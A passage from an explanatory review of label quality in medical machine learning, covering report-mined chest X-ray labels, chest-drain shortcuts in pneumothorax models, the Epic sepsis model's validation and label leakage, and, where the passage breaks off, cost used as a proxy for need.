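Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019), in *CheXpert*, tried to preserve the uncertainty in radiologists' reports. Their software searches the impression section for 14 observations and marks each as positive, negative or uncertain, or leaves it blank if the report doesn't mention it. The software has to check for expressions of doubt before negations, because a phrase like "cannot exclude pneumothorax" contains "exclude", which normally signals that a condition is absent. On 1,000 Stanford reports labelled by two radiologists, its F1 score for detecting uncertain mentions of pneumonia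 was 0.82, compared with 0.25 for the NIH software.

That advantage partly reflects the phrasing of Stanford's reports. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019) ran the CheXpert software on reports from Boston in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*. It scored only 0.47 on the same task, judged against a radiologist's labels for 687 reports. The labels also depend on which software is used. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* found that the CheXpert software and CheXbert, a labeller built on a language model, disagreed about enlarged hearts at a rate of 39.1% on the Boston reports.

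### What reports leave out and what they add

Better software can't fix every labelling error, because a report doesn't list everything visible in the image. Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *VisualCheXbert*, compared labels from reports with labels from images for the 500 cases in CheXpert's test set. One radiologist had labelled the reports' impression sections without seeing the images, and five others had labelled the images without seeing the reports. The report labels agreed poorly with the five radiologists' majority vote, with an average kappa between 0.31 and 0.43 depending on how one counts "uncertain" labels.

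Some of the gap comes from findings that the radiologist saw no reason to mention. The image panel saw an enlarged heart in 151 cases, and the report label was negative in 101 of them. Patients in intensive care have frequent X-rays, and radiologists often mention an enlarged heart only if something has changed. Sometimes they write only that nothing has changed since the last image. The labelling software then leaves the finding blank, and developers usually count blanks as negative. A report's summary can also omit something that its findings section mentions.

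In other cases the radiologist knew more than the image showed. One impression read "decreased pulmonary edema" (fluid in the lungs), which makes sense only to someone who has seen the earlier X-ray. The panel hadn't seen it and labelled the image negative. There were 49 such conflicts over oedema and 65 over pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The reports may well be more accurate about these patients, but Oakden-Rayner (2019), in *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets*, argues that labels from a blind reading may be more useful for training, since a model can learn only from what is in the image.

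The average kappa somewhat overstates the disagreement between report and image labels. The radiologist labelling reports was told to mark only the most specific finding and leave broader categories blank, while the image panel marked both. This probably explains most of the 223 conflicts over one broad category, a widened central chest. The difference in instructions doesn't affect pleural effusion, but its kappa was still only 0.51 to 0.61.

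Hedged wording causes a different kind of error. In CheXpert's training data, 12.8% of cases have an uncertain label for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and only 6.8% have a positive one. Irvin and colleagues tried counting every uncertain label as positive, and then as negative. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the positive rule gave a better AUROC (0.858 against 0.811). For consolidation, the negative rule seemed better (0.932 against 0.899), though that difference could be chance. Radiologists often write that a shadow "may represent atelectasis versus consolidation". The labelling software marks both as uncertain, but the radiologists who examined the images often settled on atelectasis, so any single rule for uncertain labels will mislabel one of the two.

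Discarding cases with hedged wording would remove a disproportionate share of poor-quality images, which a deployed model would still have to read. In *CheXthought* (2026), a collection of readers' written reasoning about chest X-rays, 84% of the records for poor-quality images contained hedges, compared with 44% for good images.

*Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for checking what probabilities radiologists' phrases correspond to. It represents each phrase as a distribution of probabilities, taken from a survey of radiologists, because people use "likely" for a range of risks and disagree about the range. "Maybe" could be a broad distribution centred on 50%. The method compares these distributions with how often the condition was present, then works out which phrases a radiologist should use more or less often, for example by replacing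 30% of "likely" with "maybe". The comparison needs a separate diagnosis for each patient, which a CT scan could supply. Developers could use the same comparison to turn hedged phrases into soft labels.

### Audits of the labels

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, checked the NIH labels by looking at about 700 images, 50 for each label. He applied a permissive standard, which accepted a label if the finding was plausibly visible, and a clinical standard, which was closer to normal practice. The table gives the share of positive labels he judged correct, alongside the results of the NIH team's own check against annotated reports.

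| Label | Check against reports | Images, permissive | Images, clinical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 100% | 70% | 52% |
| Pleural effusion | 93% | 74% | 70% |
| Pneumonia | 66% | 60% | 50% |
| Pneumothorax | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Emphysema | not tested | 14% | 10% |
| Normal | 87% | 76% | 62% |

The emphysema result arose because the word has two meanings. Pulmonary emphysema is a lung disease, while subcutaneous emphysema is air under the skin, and 86% of the images labelled emphysema showed air under the skin. A model trained on these images would learn to find the wrong condition, and a test on the same dataset would count its wrong answers as correct. The dataset's documentation gave an expected label accuracy above 90%, and many users were computer scientists who couldn't easily check an X-ray themselves.

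One radiologist did this audit, looking at 50 images per label at reduced quality. He checked only whether each image showed what its label claimed, so the audit doesn't measure how many findings the labels missed. Mined NIH labels did much better in *Automated abnormality classification of chest radiographs using deep convolutional neural networks*, where they matched the majority vote of three radiologists on 97% of images. That study asked only whether an X-ray was normal or abnormal, which is an easier question, but Oakden-Rayner's figure for "normal" labels was also far below 97%. The two studies probably used quite different selections of images. *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise* reports results closer to Oakden-Rayner's. Three doctors who weren't radiologists judged between 61% and 84% of sampled NIH and CheXpert labels correct.

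Auditors disagree with each other too. Eight radiologists labelled the CheXpert test set, and the majority vote of five of them became the reference standard. Abdalla and Fine (2023), in *Hurdles to Artificial Intelligence Deployment*, studied how much that standard depends on which five vote. *CheXpert chest radiograph test annotations* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and Ko, 2019), a catalogue entry for these labels, reports agreement above 90% for pneumothorax and for support devices such as tubes, and low agreement for pneumonia and consolidation. The high figure is weaker evidence of reliability for pneumothorax than for devices. Fewer than a tenth of the test images show a pneumothorax, so chance agreement is high, whereas about half show a device.

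*Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (Duggan, Reicher and colleagues, 2021) compared the readings of two separate panels, which Krause and colleagues' eye study did not do. The panels, each with three radiologists per image, read 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. Members first read the images alone, then discussed their disagreements anonymously online. The table shows agreement between the two panels on a scale similar to kappa, where 1 is perfect. Under the "any of three" rule, a finding counts if at least one member reports it.

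| Finding | Single readers | Majority votes | Any of three | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Pulmonary oedema | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

The best way to combine expert readings depends on why the experts disagree. Readers miss subtle fractures but accept them once a colleague points them out, so counting a fracture if any of three readers reports it works as well as discussion. For oedema, they disagree about how much fluid is enough to count, and discussion helps somewhat. For nodules and pneumothorax, discussion didn't improve on a vote. Each panel settled most of its disputes in two rounds, but the two panels reached opposite conclusions about at least one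 suspected pneumothorax.

### The chest drain and the untreated patient

A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often insert a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. Oakden-Rayner found drains in 80% of the NIH images labelled as pneumothorax, and in many of these the lung no longer looked collapsed. The label was still defensible, since the patient was being treated for a pneumothorax, but he asks what a model could learn from such images "other than the appearance of chest tubes".

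Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, tested a model trained on these labels. Its AUROC for pneumothorax was 0.87, about the same as in published work. For patients with a drain it was 0.94, and for patients without one it was 0.77. This is an example of hidden stratification, in which an overall score conceals poor performance on a group that nobody labelled. The model's reliance on the drain is known as shortcut learning, because it uses a feature that goes along with the label in the data and isn't part of the disease. (Label leakage, which matters for sepsis models, is closely related.)

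Suppose a hospital uses the model to move urgent X-rays to the front of the radiologist's queue. A woman comes to the emergency department with sudden chest pain. She has a pneumothorax but no drain, because nobody has diagnosed her yet. In training, a drain was the feature that most often accompanied the pneumothorax label, so her X-ray gets a low score and waits, even though an untreated pneumothorax can be life-threatening. The model also flags a man on a surgical ward whose doctors put in a drain two days ago. This counts as a true positive, but his doctors already know about the pneumothorax.

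Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax have drains, and the model flags 76 of those 80 but only 10 of the other 20. Its overall sensitivity is 86%, but it is only 50% among the patients without drains, who are the ones a flag could help. Net benefit would not reveal this either, because it counts all 86 true positives equally. The woman and these figures are invented, and the model was a research model, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reasonably worry that a regulator could approve a similar product based on its overall score.

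The same shortcut can look like bias against one sex. Earlier studies had found that pneumothorax models performed differently for men and women. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) notes that the share of patients with drains also differs by sex. The performance gap was statistically significant with the natural distribution of drains, but not after the researchers balanced it. They conclude that the shortcut causes a large part of the gap.

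Hidden stratification can also occur without shortcuts or report-mined labels. A hip fracture model with an AUROC of 0.994 found 98% of all fractures but only 90% of subtle ones, which doctors are most likely to need help with. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that newer models that process both images and text can perform well on average while failing on particular findings. The result held up on a separate set of pneumothorax images that a radiologist had outlined by hand.

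A model can also take a shortcut by recognising where an X-ray came from. Suppose a dataset combines equal numbers of images from two hospitals, and 30% of patients at one have pneumonia but only 2% at the other. A model that used only the hospital to predict pneumonia would have an AUROC of 0.76 on the combined data and 0.5 within either hospital. X-rays contain many clues to their origin, including differences between scanners. When Johnson and colleagues' reviewers checked the Boston images for personal information, they found text such as "MICU", for medical intensive care unit, printed on the image. A model could use such marks to predict that a patient was very ill without using any information from the lungs.

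### Safeguards

Relabelling the test set, as Oakden-Rayner recommends, is the most direct protection against models that score well by reproducing flawed labels. Majkowska, Mittal and colleagues (2019) at Google developed models to detect four findings, using images from ChestX-ray14 and a hospital network. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* explains that panels of radiologists adjudicated the labels on thousands of test images, and four other radiologists read the same images for comparison.

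A relabelled test set can also show that a model is at least as accurate as the report labels. Irvin and colleagues compared both with the majority vote of five radiologists who had looked at the images. The model did at least as well as the report labels on four of the five findings tested, even when every uncertain label counted as correct. Random errors in the training labels had probably partly cancelled out, as with Google's eye photographs. The drain problem is different, because more images with drains would only reinforce the shortcut.

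Relabelling would expose that shortcut only if the panel required visible air and didn't accept a drain as proof. A more reliable test is to score the model separately on patients without drains, but someone must first suspect that drains matter. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find such groups. Experts can list and label the important subgroups in advance, a radiologist can look through the model's errors for patterns (which is how they noticed the drains), or software can sort the images into clusters and compare error rates. Clustering separated the pneumothorax images well, with drains in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, but it was of little use on a set of bone X-rays. Checking only recorded attributes such as age and sex is common but misses unrecorded differences, as *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral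 Domain Analysis* (2026) points out.

When experts can't settle a finding from an X-ray, the reference has to come from elsewhere. Duggan and colleagues suggest that nodules may need another type of scan. An older Japanese dataset uses CT to confirm its nodules, but it has only 247 images. A later diagnosis can also serve as the reference. Both methods favour patients whose doctors were worried enough to investigate further, so a nodule that nobody followed up would still be missing.

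Testing at another hospital helps detect when a network relies on features of the scanner or hospital. Health Imaging reports that in one comparison, networks trained on radiologists' labels scored much higher on NIH data than networks trained on labels mined from reports. The networks trained on mined labels also performed markedly worse on 525 X-rays from an emergency department in Singapore than on the NIH data. That drop could come from the labels, the change of hospital or both.

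### Language models as labellers

Language models have made the software much better at reading reports. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) used GPT-5.4 to relabel 24,434 chest CT reports for 18 abnormalities. The new labels matched the dataset's existing ones in 96.4% of cases (kappa 0.884). Radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 72. If that sample is typical, nearly 12,000 of the roughly 440,000 existing labels were wrong. The radiologists also sided with GPT-5.4 in 91 of 99 disagreements about enlarged lymph nodes, the abnormality with the lowest agreement.

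Language models can also extract more detail. The labeller in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) covers 76 kinds of abnormality, compared with 13 for a similar earlier one. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) converts hedges into probabilities by having language models compare pairs of sentences for certainty. This takes context into account, so "probably pneumonia" and "probably pneumonia given patient history" can get different values. These soft labels seem clearly better than a forced yes or no, but they describe how sure the radiologist sounded, which may not match how often the radiologist was right.

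None of this recovers what the original radiologist didn't write down. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, a qualified radiologist labelled the reports, and the labels still agreed poorly with the images. To address this, they trained a language model to predict, from the report, what an image model would detect in the X-ray. Its labels matched the image panel's better than the radiologist's did, with F1 scores 0.12 to 0.21 higher. Part of that gain probably comes from filling in broad categories that the radiologist had instructions to leave blank. Also, if the image model has learned to look for drains, the new labels may have the same flaw.

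## Sepsis alerts and the competing definitions of sepsis

No single scan or blood test confirms sepsis, so doctors infer it from blood pressure, laboratory results and signs of infection. Other serious illnesses can look much the same. Researchers therefore label patients by applying one of several written definitions to hospital records.

Sepsis contributes to about one in three deaths in American hospitals, according to Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A false alarm does less damage than a delay, but it takes up staff time and can lead to unnecessary antibiotics.

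### A label taken from hospital bills

Epic Systems, which makes electronic record software for hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model uses data already in a patient's record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Version 1 was a logistic regression, which adds up its inputs with fixed weights. Epic set those weights using records from three health care organisations.

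In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, who helped to test Epic's model there, explains that Epic labelled patients in the training data as septic if the hospital had billed for sepsis. It set the start of sepsis at the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. As Singh puts it, Epic built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. A hospital would also probably not have billed for sepsis that nobody recognised, so the patient would have been labelled as not having sepsis.

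At one hospital, according to an article by Aquino in CAP Today, a score of 6 in the emergency department or 8 on a ward triggers a pop-up message that the patient is at risk. The clinician then opens a set of standard sepsis orders or records a reason not to, for example that treatment has already begun.

Hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's sepsis model before anyone outside the company had published a large test of it. Epic gave its customers performance figures, but researchers who later tested the model complained of "an underbelly of confidential, non-peer-reviewed model performance documents", according to McKnight's Senior Living.

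### The first large independent test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, which had supplied none of the training data. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83.

At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these patients had sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed the other 1,709 septic patients, so its sensitivity was 33%. Clinicians had already given timely antibiotics to all but 183 of the 843, so many of them didn't need the alert. Staff would have had to review about 38 flagged patients to find one of these 183.

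(Press reports sometimes garbled the main result. MedCity News (2021) wrote that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time, which confuses AUROC with accuracy. Accuracy at the alert threshold was about 80%.)

Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the fine-tuning that should come before deployment and had chosen a threshold that flagged a broad group of patients. Its spokesperson told TechTarget that the model is meant to find patients who are hard to recognise, and that in real use it would probably have identified 183 people whom clinicians might otherwise have missed. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic also pointed to a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, which associated the system with a 4% reduction in sepsis mortality.

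The point about the 183 patients is fair. If treating sepsis late is more than 37 times as bad as reviewing a patient needlessly, 38 reviews per late-treated patient are worthwhile. But that assumes staff still respond properly after dozens of false alarms, which the study didn't test. The objection about the threshold is weaker. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and a higher one would have missed even more cases than the two thirds already missed. The threshold also doesn't affect AUROC. If version 1 had fixed coefficients, as Dutta and colleagues describe, fine-tuning could not have changed much.

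Singh, who was less critical than the headlines, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis and its timing. Under the Michigan definition, patients counted as septic if they met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or if they had a relevant diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure. So even the independent test relied partly on codes, though a code alone wasn't enough.

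Results elsewhere varied. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined three studies of version 1, covering 11 sets of results. The pooled AUROC was 0.65, with individual hospitals between 0.54 and 0.72, all below Epic's range. Two of the three studies used Michigan patients from overlapping periods, so the analysis counts some people twice, but the other nine sets of results came from different hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. One possible reason is that sepsis is harder to tell apart from other problems in very sick patients.

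A change in the patients can also disrupt an unaltered model. The number of sepsis alerts jumped at 24 American hospitals when COVID-19 arrived, even though the hospitals had fewer patients, according to Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*.

### Label leakage

Suppose a doctor sees a feverish patient at noon, suspects sepsis, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. At 12:15 the model recalculates its score, partly from the antibiotic order, and raises an alert. At 13:00 the patient's test results meet the formal definition of sepsis. A standard evaluation would credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, although the doctor suspected sepsis first. This is label leakage, in which the inputs reveal the outcome the model is meant to predict. Version 1 was especially prone to this because its inputs included antibiotics.

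Kamran and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They evaluated the same model three times, discarding more of its later predictions each time. In the strictest test, they kept only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which may mean a clinician suspects sepsis.

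| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before clinicians showed any suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Since 4.9% of stays involved sepsis, a PPV of 5% means that a patient with an early alert was barely more likely than average to have sepsis. The second row shows the usual method of evaluation, which hides this problem because clinicians generally act before the patient meets the definition. In 84.8% of the septic stays, they placed at least one of the four orders before then.

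Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Records contain less data early in a stay, with a median of 22 clinical orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when patients met the criteria. To separate the two effects, the researchers built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC also fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUROC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, so the lack of early data may account for more than half of its drop.

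The scoring method also affected the results. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score in the period counted. Patients without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours, while septic patients met the criteria after a median of 5 hours, so many of those without sepsis had far longer to reach a high score by chance. That may be why the result of 0.47 fell below 0.5, and it may be a little too low. In the whole-stay analysis, the method raises the result instead, because septic patients stayed for a median of 268 hours. This is another reason the 0.87 is too high.

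### Models that relearn the definition

A model can also score well by learning the rule researchers used to make the labels. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023), in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling*, demonstrate this with data from 620 intensive-care patients in Mannheim, Germany. They used Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. Doctors measure the dysfunction with the SOFA score, which gives points for six organ systems.

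The points for the liver depend only on bilirubin, a substance in the blood. A level just above 1.2 mg/dl gives one point, for example, and anything above 11.9 gives four. The researchers trained a neural network to predict these points from 43 measurements, including bilirubin, and it was right 97% of the time. When they withheld bilirubin, the network predicted zero points for almost everyone, and its accuracy fell to 76%, roughly the share of cases where zero was correct. The network had learned the table doctors already had for converting bilirubin into points, and almost nothing else about the liver.

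The result for sepsis was similar. A simple interpretable model explained 98% of the variation in the Sepsis-3 labels when its inputs included whether doctors suspected an infection, compared with 6% without that input. Doctors counted as suspecting an infection if they had taken blood cultures and given antibiotics. Nearly all the infected patients in this dataset also had organ dysfunction, so the labels nearly matched the doctors' suspicions.

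Hagmann and colleagues distinguish this problem from leakage, in which a model receives an input it shouldn't have, such as information from the future. A doctor diagnosing liver failure can legitimately look at bilirubin, but using the same measurement as an input and as part of the label causes a problem. The researchers suggest either keeping the inputs separate from the measurements that define the label, or training a model to forecast those measurements and then applying the definition to the forecast. Their experiments diagnosed patients at a single moment. They expect the problem to carry over to prediction, since today's bilirubin resembles tomorrow's, but they didn't test that.

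### Version 2

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, before the Michigan results came out, and released it in 2022. Epic switched the label to the international consensus definition. A spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that sepsis "doesn't have a single, universally accepted definition". Version 2 replaced the fixed weights with a large collection of decision trees, which each hospital can retrain on its own records.

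*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays in four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. To compare the systems, the researchers found the threshold for each one at which the model caught 60% of septic patients.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold for 60% sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
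|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

A score of 20 would trigger an alert at Michigan but at none of the other hospitals, so a hospital can't safely copy another's threshold. AUROC was highest at MetroHealth, but positive predictive value was lower there than at Oregon because sepsis was less than a third as common.

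Version 2 is clearly better than version 1, which had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84 on the same patients. But comparing 0.92 with the old figure of 0.63 would exaggerate the improvement, because the new study includes people who visited the emergency department and went home. A model can easily rank someone with a sprained ankle as lower risk than someone with pneumonia. In Dutta and colleagues' data, version 2 had an AUROC of 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department.

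Leakage seems to be a smaller problem now. When Wong and colleagues (2026) counted only scores from before clinicians ordered antibiotics, cultures or lactate, AUROC fell by just 0.01 to 0.03. Dutta and colleagues found no loss under Sepsis-3 when they cut off scores at the first culture or antibiotic order. But when they cut them off at the first lactate order, AUROC dropped from 0.89 to 0.75. They conclude that performance didn't degrade significantly. That seems too generous, because a lactate order was the most common first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis in Kamran and colleagues' study.

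The new label still depends on what clinicians did. It requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so a septic patient whom nobody treated is labeled as not having sepsis. If the model flagged such a patient, any evaluation based on this label would count the alert as a false alarm, even though these are the patients an early warning could help most.

### Three definitions applied to the same patients

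Dutta and colleagues ran version 2 at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham in Massachusetts and scored it under three definitions of sepsis. Researchers usually use Sepsis-3. American hospitals use SEP-1 to report the quality of their sepsis care. The Adult Sepsis Event is the CDC's surveillance definition, and it requires sustained antibiotic treatment as well as organ dysfunction. For each definition, the last two columns use the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

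| Definition | Cases among 198,494 encounters | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

The number of patients counted as septic varied by a factor of nearly 2.5 depending on the definition, although the patients and the model's scores were the same. The definitions also differ on when sepsis starts. Sepsis-3 times onset from a culture or antibiotics, while SEP-1 times it from when signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction are both present. This difference changes how much warning the model appears to give.

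Which definition the model fits best depends on the metric. The model was trained on Sepsis-3 labels, and its PPV was highest for Sepsis-3, partly because the most cases meet that definition. Its AUROC was highest for SEP-1. Depending on the definition used, a vendor or a critic could truthfully report an AUROC of 0.94 or 0.85 for the same model. Comparing two sepsis models from separate studies is therefore close to meaningless unless both studies used the same definition and similar patients.

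None of the three definitions is right for every purpose. Dutta and colleagues say that, judged against doctors' review of medical records, the infection criteria of Sepsis-3 catch more true infections than those of the Adult Sepsis Event but also produce more false positives. A hospital that wants to treat patients early might reasonably prefer the Sepsis-3 criteria, while a health agency counting cases over many years might not.

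### The alert burden at one hospital

Wong and colleagues (2026) studied 32,642 encounters over four months at the University of Michigan, 1,345 of them with sepsis. At 60% sensitivity, the model would flag about 807 septic patients and miss 538. At 83% specificity, it would also flag about 5,320 patients without sepsis. Staff would see about 51 flagged patients a day, 44 of them false alarms.

Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count isn't yet available, and 30% of Michigan's septic patients had already met the definition by then. The researchers also excluded these patients from the figures above. Including them, the model gives a usable warning for only about 42% of septic patients. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that clinicians didn't need a warning.

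If each false alarm takes ten minutes to check, the hospital would spend about seven and a half hours of staff time on them every day. About 7% of Michigan's septic patients died in hospital, so 58 deaths would be expected among the 807. If each correct alert brings treatment forward by an hour, which is optimistic, and an hour's delay raises mortality by 4%, the alerts would prevent about two deaths in four months. For each death prevented, staff would check roughly 2,300 false alarms, which would take under 400 hours.

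Most people would probably think that worthwhile, which suggests that a low PPV doesn't by itself make an alert useless. Kamran and colleagues cite a recommended PPV of 60%, which version 2 never reached at any threshold in Dutta and colleagues' study. That target looks too strict when a missed case is so much worse than a short check. The calculation's weak point is the hour saved. If doctors have already started treatment, or have stopped reading the alerts, the alert takes staff time and brings no benefit. Needless antibiotics would add to the harm. The 4% figure also comes largely from observational research, so earlier treatment might save fewer lives than the figure implies.

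The count of 51 a day includes only the first alert for each patient. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, and one patient can stay above the threshold for hours. If Michigan's staff responded to every high score, they would make 35 checks for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Hospitals therefore use alert silencing, which blocks further alerts about a patient for a set time, such as eight hours. Wong and colleagues (2026) found that silencing greatly reduced the number of alerts, though it can't make any individual alert more accurate.

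Silencing can also suppress correct alerts. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) studied version 2 in 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. When they used each patient's highest score, AUROC was 0.86. When they judged the scores hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours, it was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. Adding eight hours of silence after each alert lowered it to 0.53. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off an early false alarm, which then silences the alerts closer to the event.

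That result seems too pessimistic as a guide to practice, because a nurse who saw the first alert may still be watching the patient when the second is muted. Dutta and colleagues also judged individual scores over eight hours and got an AUROC of 0.84. Their model had local training, and they pooled scores from all stages of a stay, whereas Tuttle and colleagues averaged separate results for each hour. The gap between 0.62 and 0.84 shows how much results can depend on the method.

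### Silent trials and local training

In a silent trial, the model runs on current patients' data but staff don't see its output. Both Boston studies worked this way. This tests the model on the data available at each moment, when some results may be late or missing, and false alarms don't affect staff or patients while the hospital chooses a threshold. Patel and colleagues recommend a silent trial as the minimum before a hospital switches on any of Epic's models.

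Running a model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, also prevents the alerts from influencing the labels. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organ dysfunction has another cause, the patient then meets the Sepsis-3 criteria and the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this risk in their study, as the four health systems depended on live alerts and couldn't turn them off. They found that sepsis rates hadn't changed since the switch to version 2, but this is only partly reassuring because version 1 had been issuing alerts during the earlier period.

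Local training means refitting the model to a hospital's own past patients while keeping the vendor's design and list of inputs. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 earlier encounters, and Epic advises at least 35,000. Version 1's performance varied so much between hospitals that there is good reason to expect local training to help, but there is little direct evidence that it does. All four health systems in the 2026 validation had locally trained their models, so the study couldn't compare them with versions that hadn't been. Tuttle and colleagues found a PPV of 14.5% at 62% sensitivity without local training, and Dutta and colleagues found 20% at 60% sensitivity with it, but the two teams studied different patients and applied Sepsis-3 differently. Local training can also build a hospital's habits into the model. If its doctors order cultures and antibiotics very freely, for example,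 its Sepsis-3 labels will reflect that.

### Effects on patients

The best evidence that the alert helps is a randomised study that MetroHealth ran in its emergency department before version 2. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes* reports that the hospital assigned about 600 patients over five months to standard care with or without the early warning system. According to MetroHealth, patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner and had more days alive and out of hospital.

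The model's results at Michigan were poor, but version 1 worked better in MetroHealth's emergency department, where Dutta and colleagues cite an AUROC of 0.77. The hospital had also reviewed every step of its response to sepsis, and the alert went to pharmacists as well as clinicians. Even an alert that only repeats a doctor's suspicion could get antibiotics to the bedside sooner. The study therefore supports the alert combined with the new procedures, at one hospital, and can't separate their effects.

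Other results conflict. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues that found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. In 2023, Cull and colleagues compared patients before and after one hospital introduced the alert, and found 44% lower odds of dying from sepsis afterwards. Unadjusted mortality fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. Dutta and colleagues distrust this result, because the study identified sepsis from billing codes and the alert may have led doctors to diagnose milder cases. Those extra diagnoses could lower the mortality rate substantially without saving any lives. For example, if 24 of 100 septic patients die, and doctors start diagnosing another 50 patients with mild sepsis who all survive, mortality falls from 24% to 16%.

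Neither Wong and colleagues (2026) nor Dutta and colleagues measured whether version 2 changes patient outcomes. By August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals were using version 2 for live predictions and more than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1.

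## Health-care cost and knee pain as choices of label

Epic's first sepsis model was trained on billing codes for the disease it was meant to predict. Many American health systems choose patients for extra care using models trained to predict how much a patient's care will cost, which is a less direct measure of illness. Cost is a convenient proxy label for need because insurers record it for everyone they cover. But a model can predict spending well and still pass over people who need help.

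### Illness at equal scores

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that selected patients for "high-risk care management". These programmes give people with complicated illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. By industry estimates, similar tools score about 200 million Americans a year.

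The model used a year of insurance claims data, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict a patient's total medical costs for the following year. The hospital in the study automatically put patients forward for the programme if they scored in the top 3%, and prompted doctors to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients. They compared how ill Black and White patients with the same score turned out to be. If the score reflects need equally well for both groups, then

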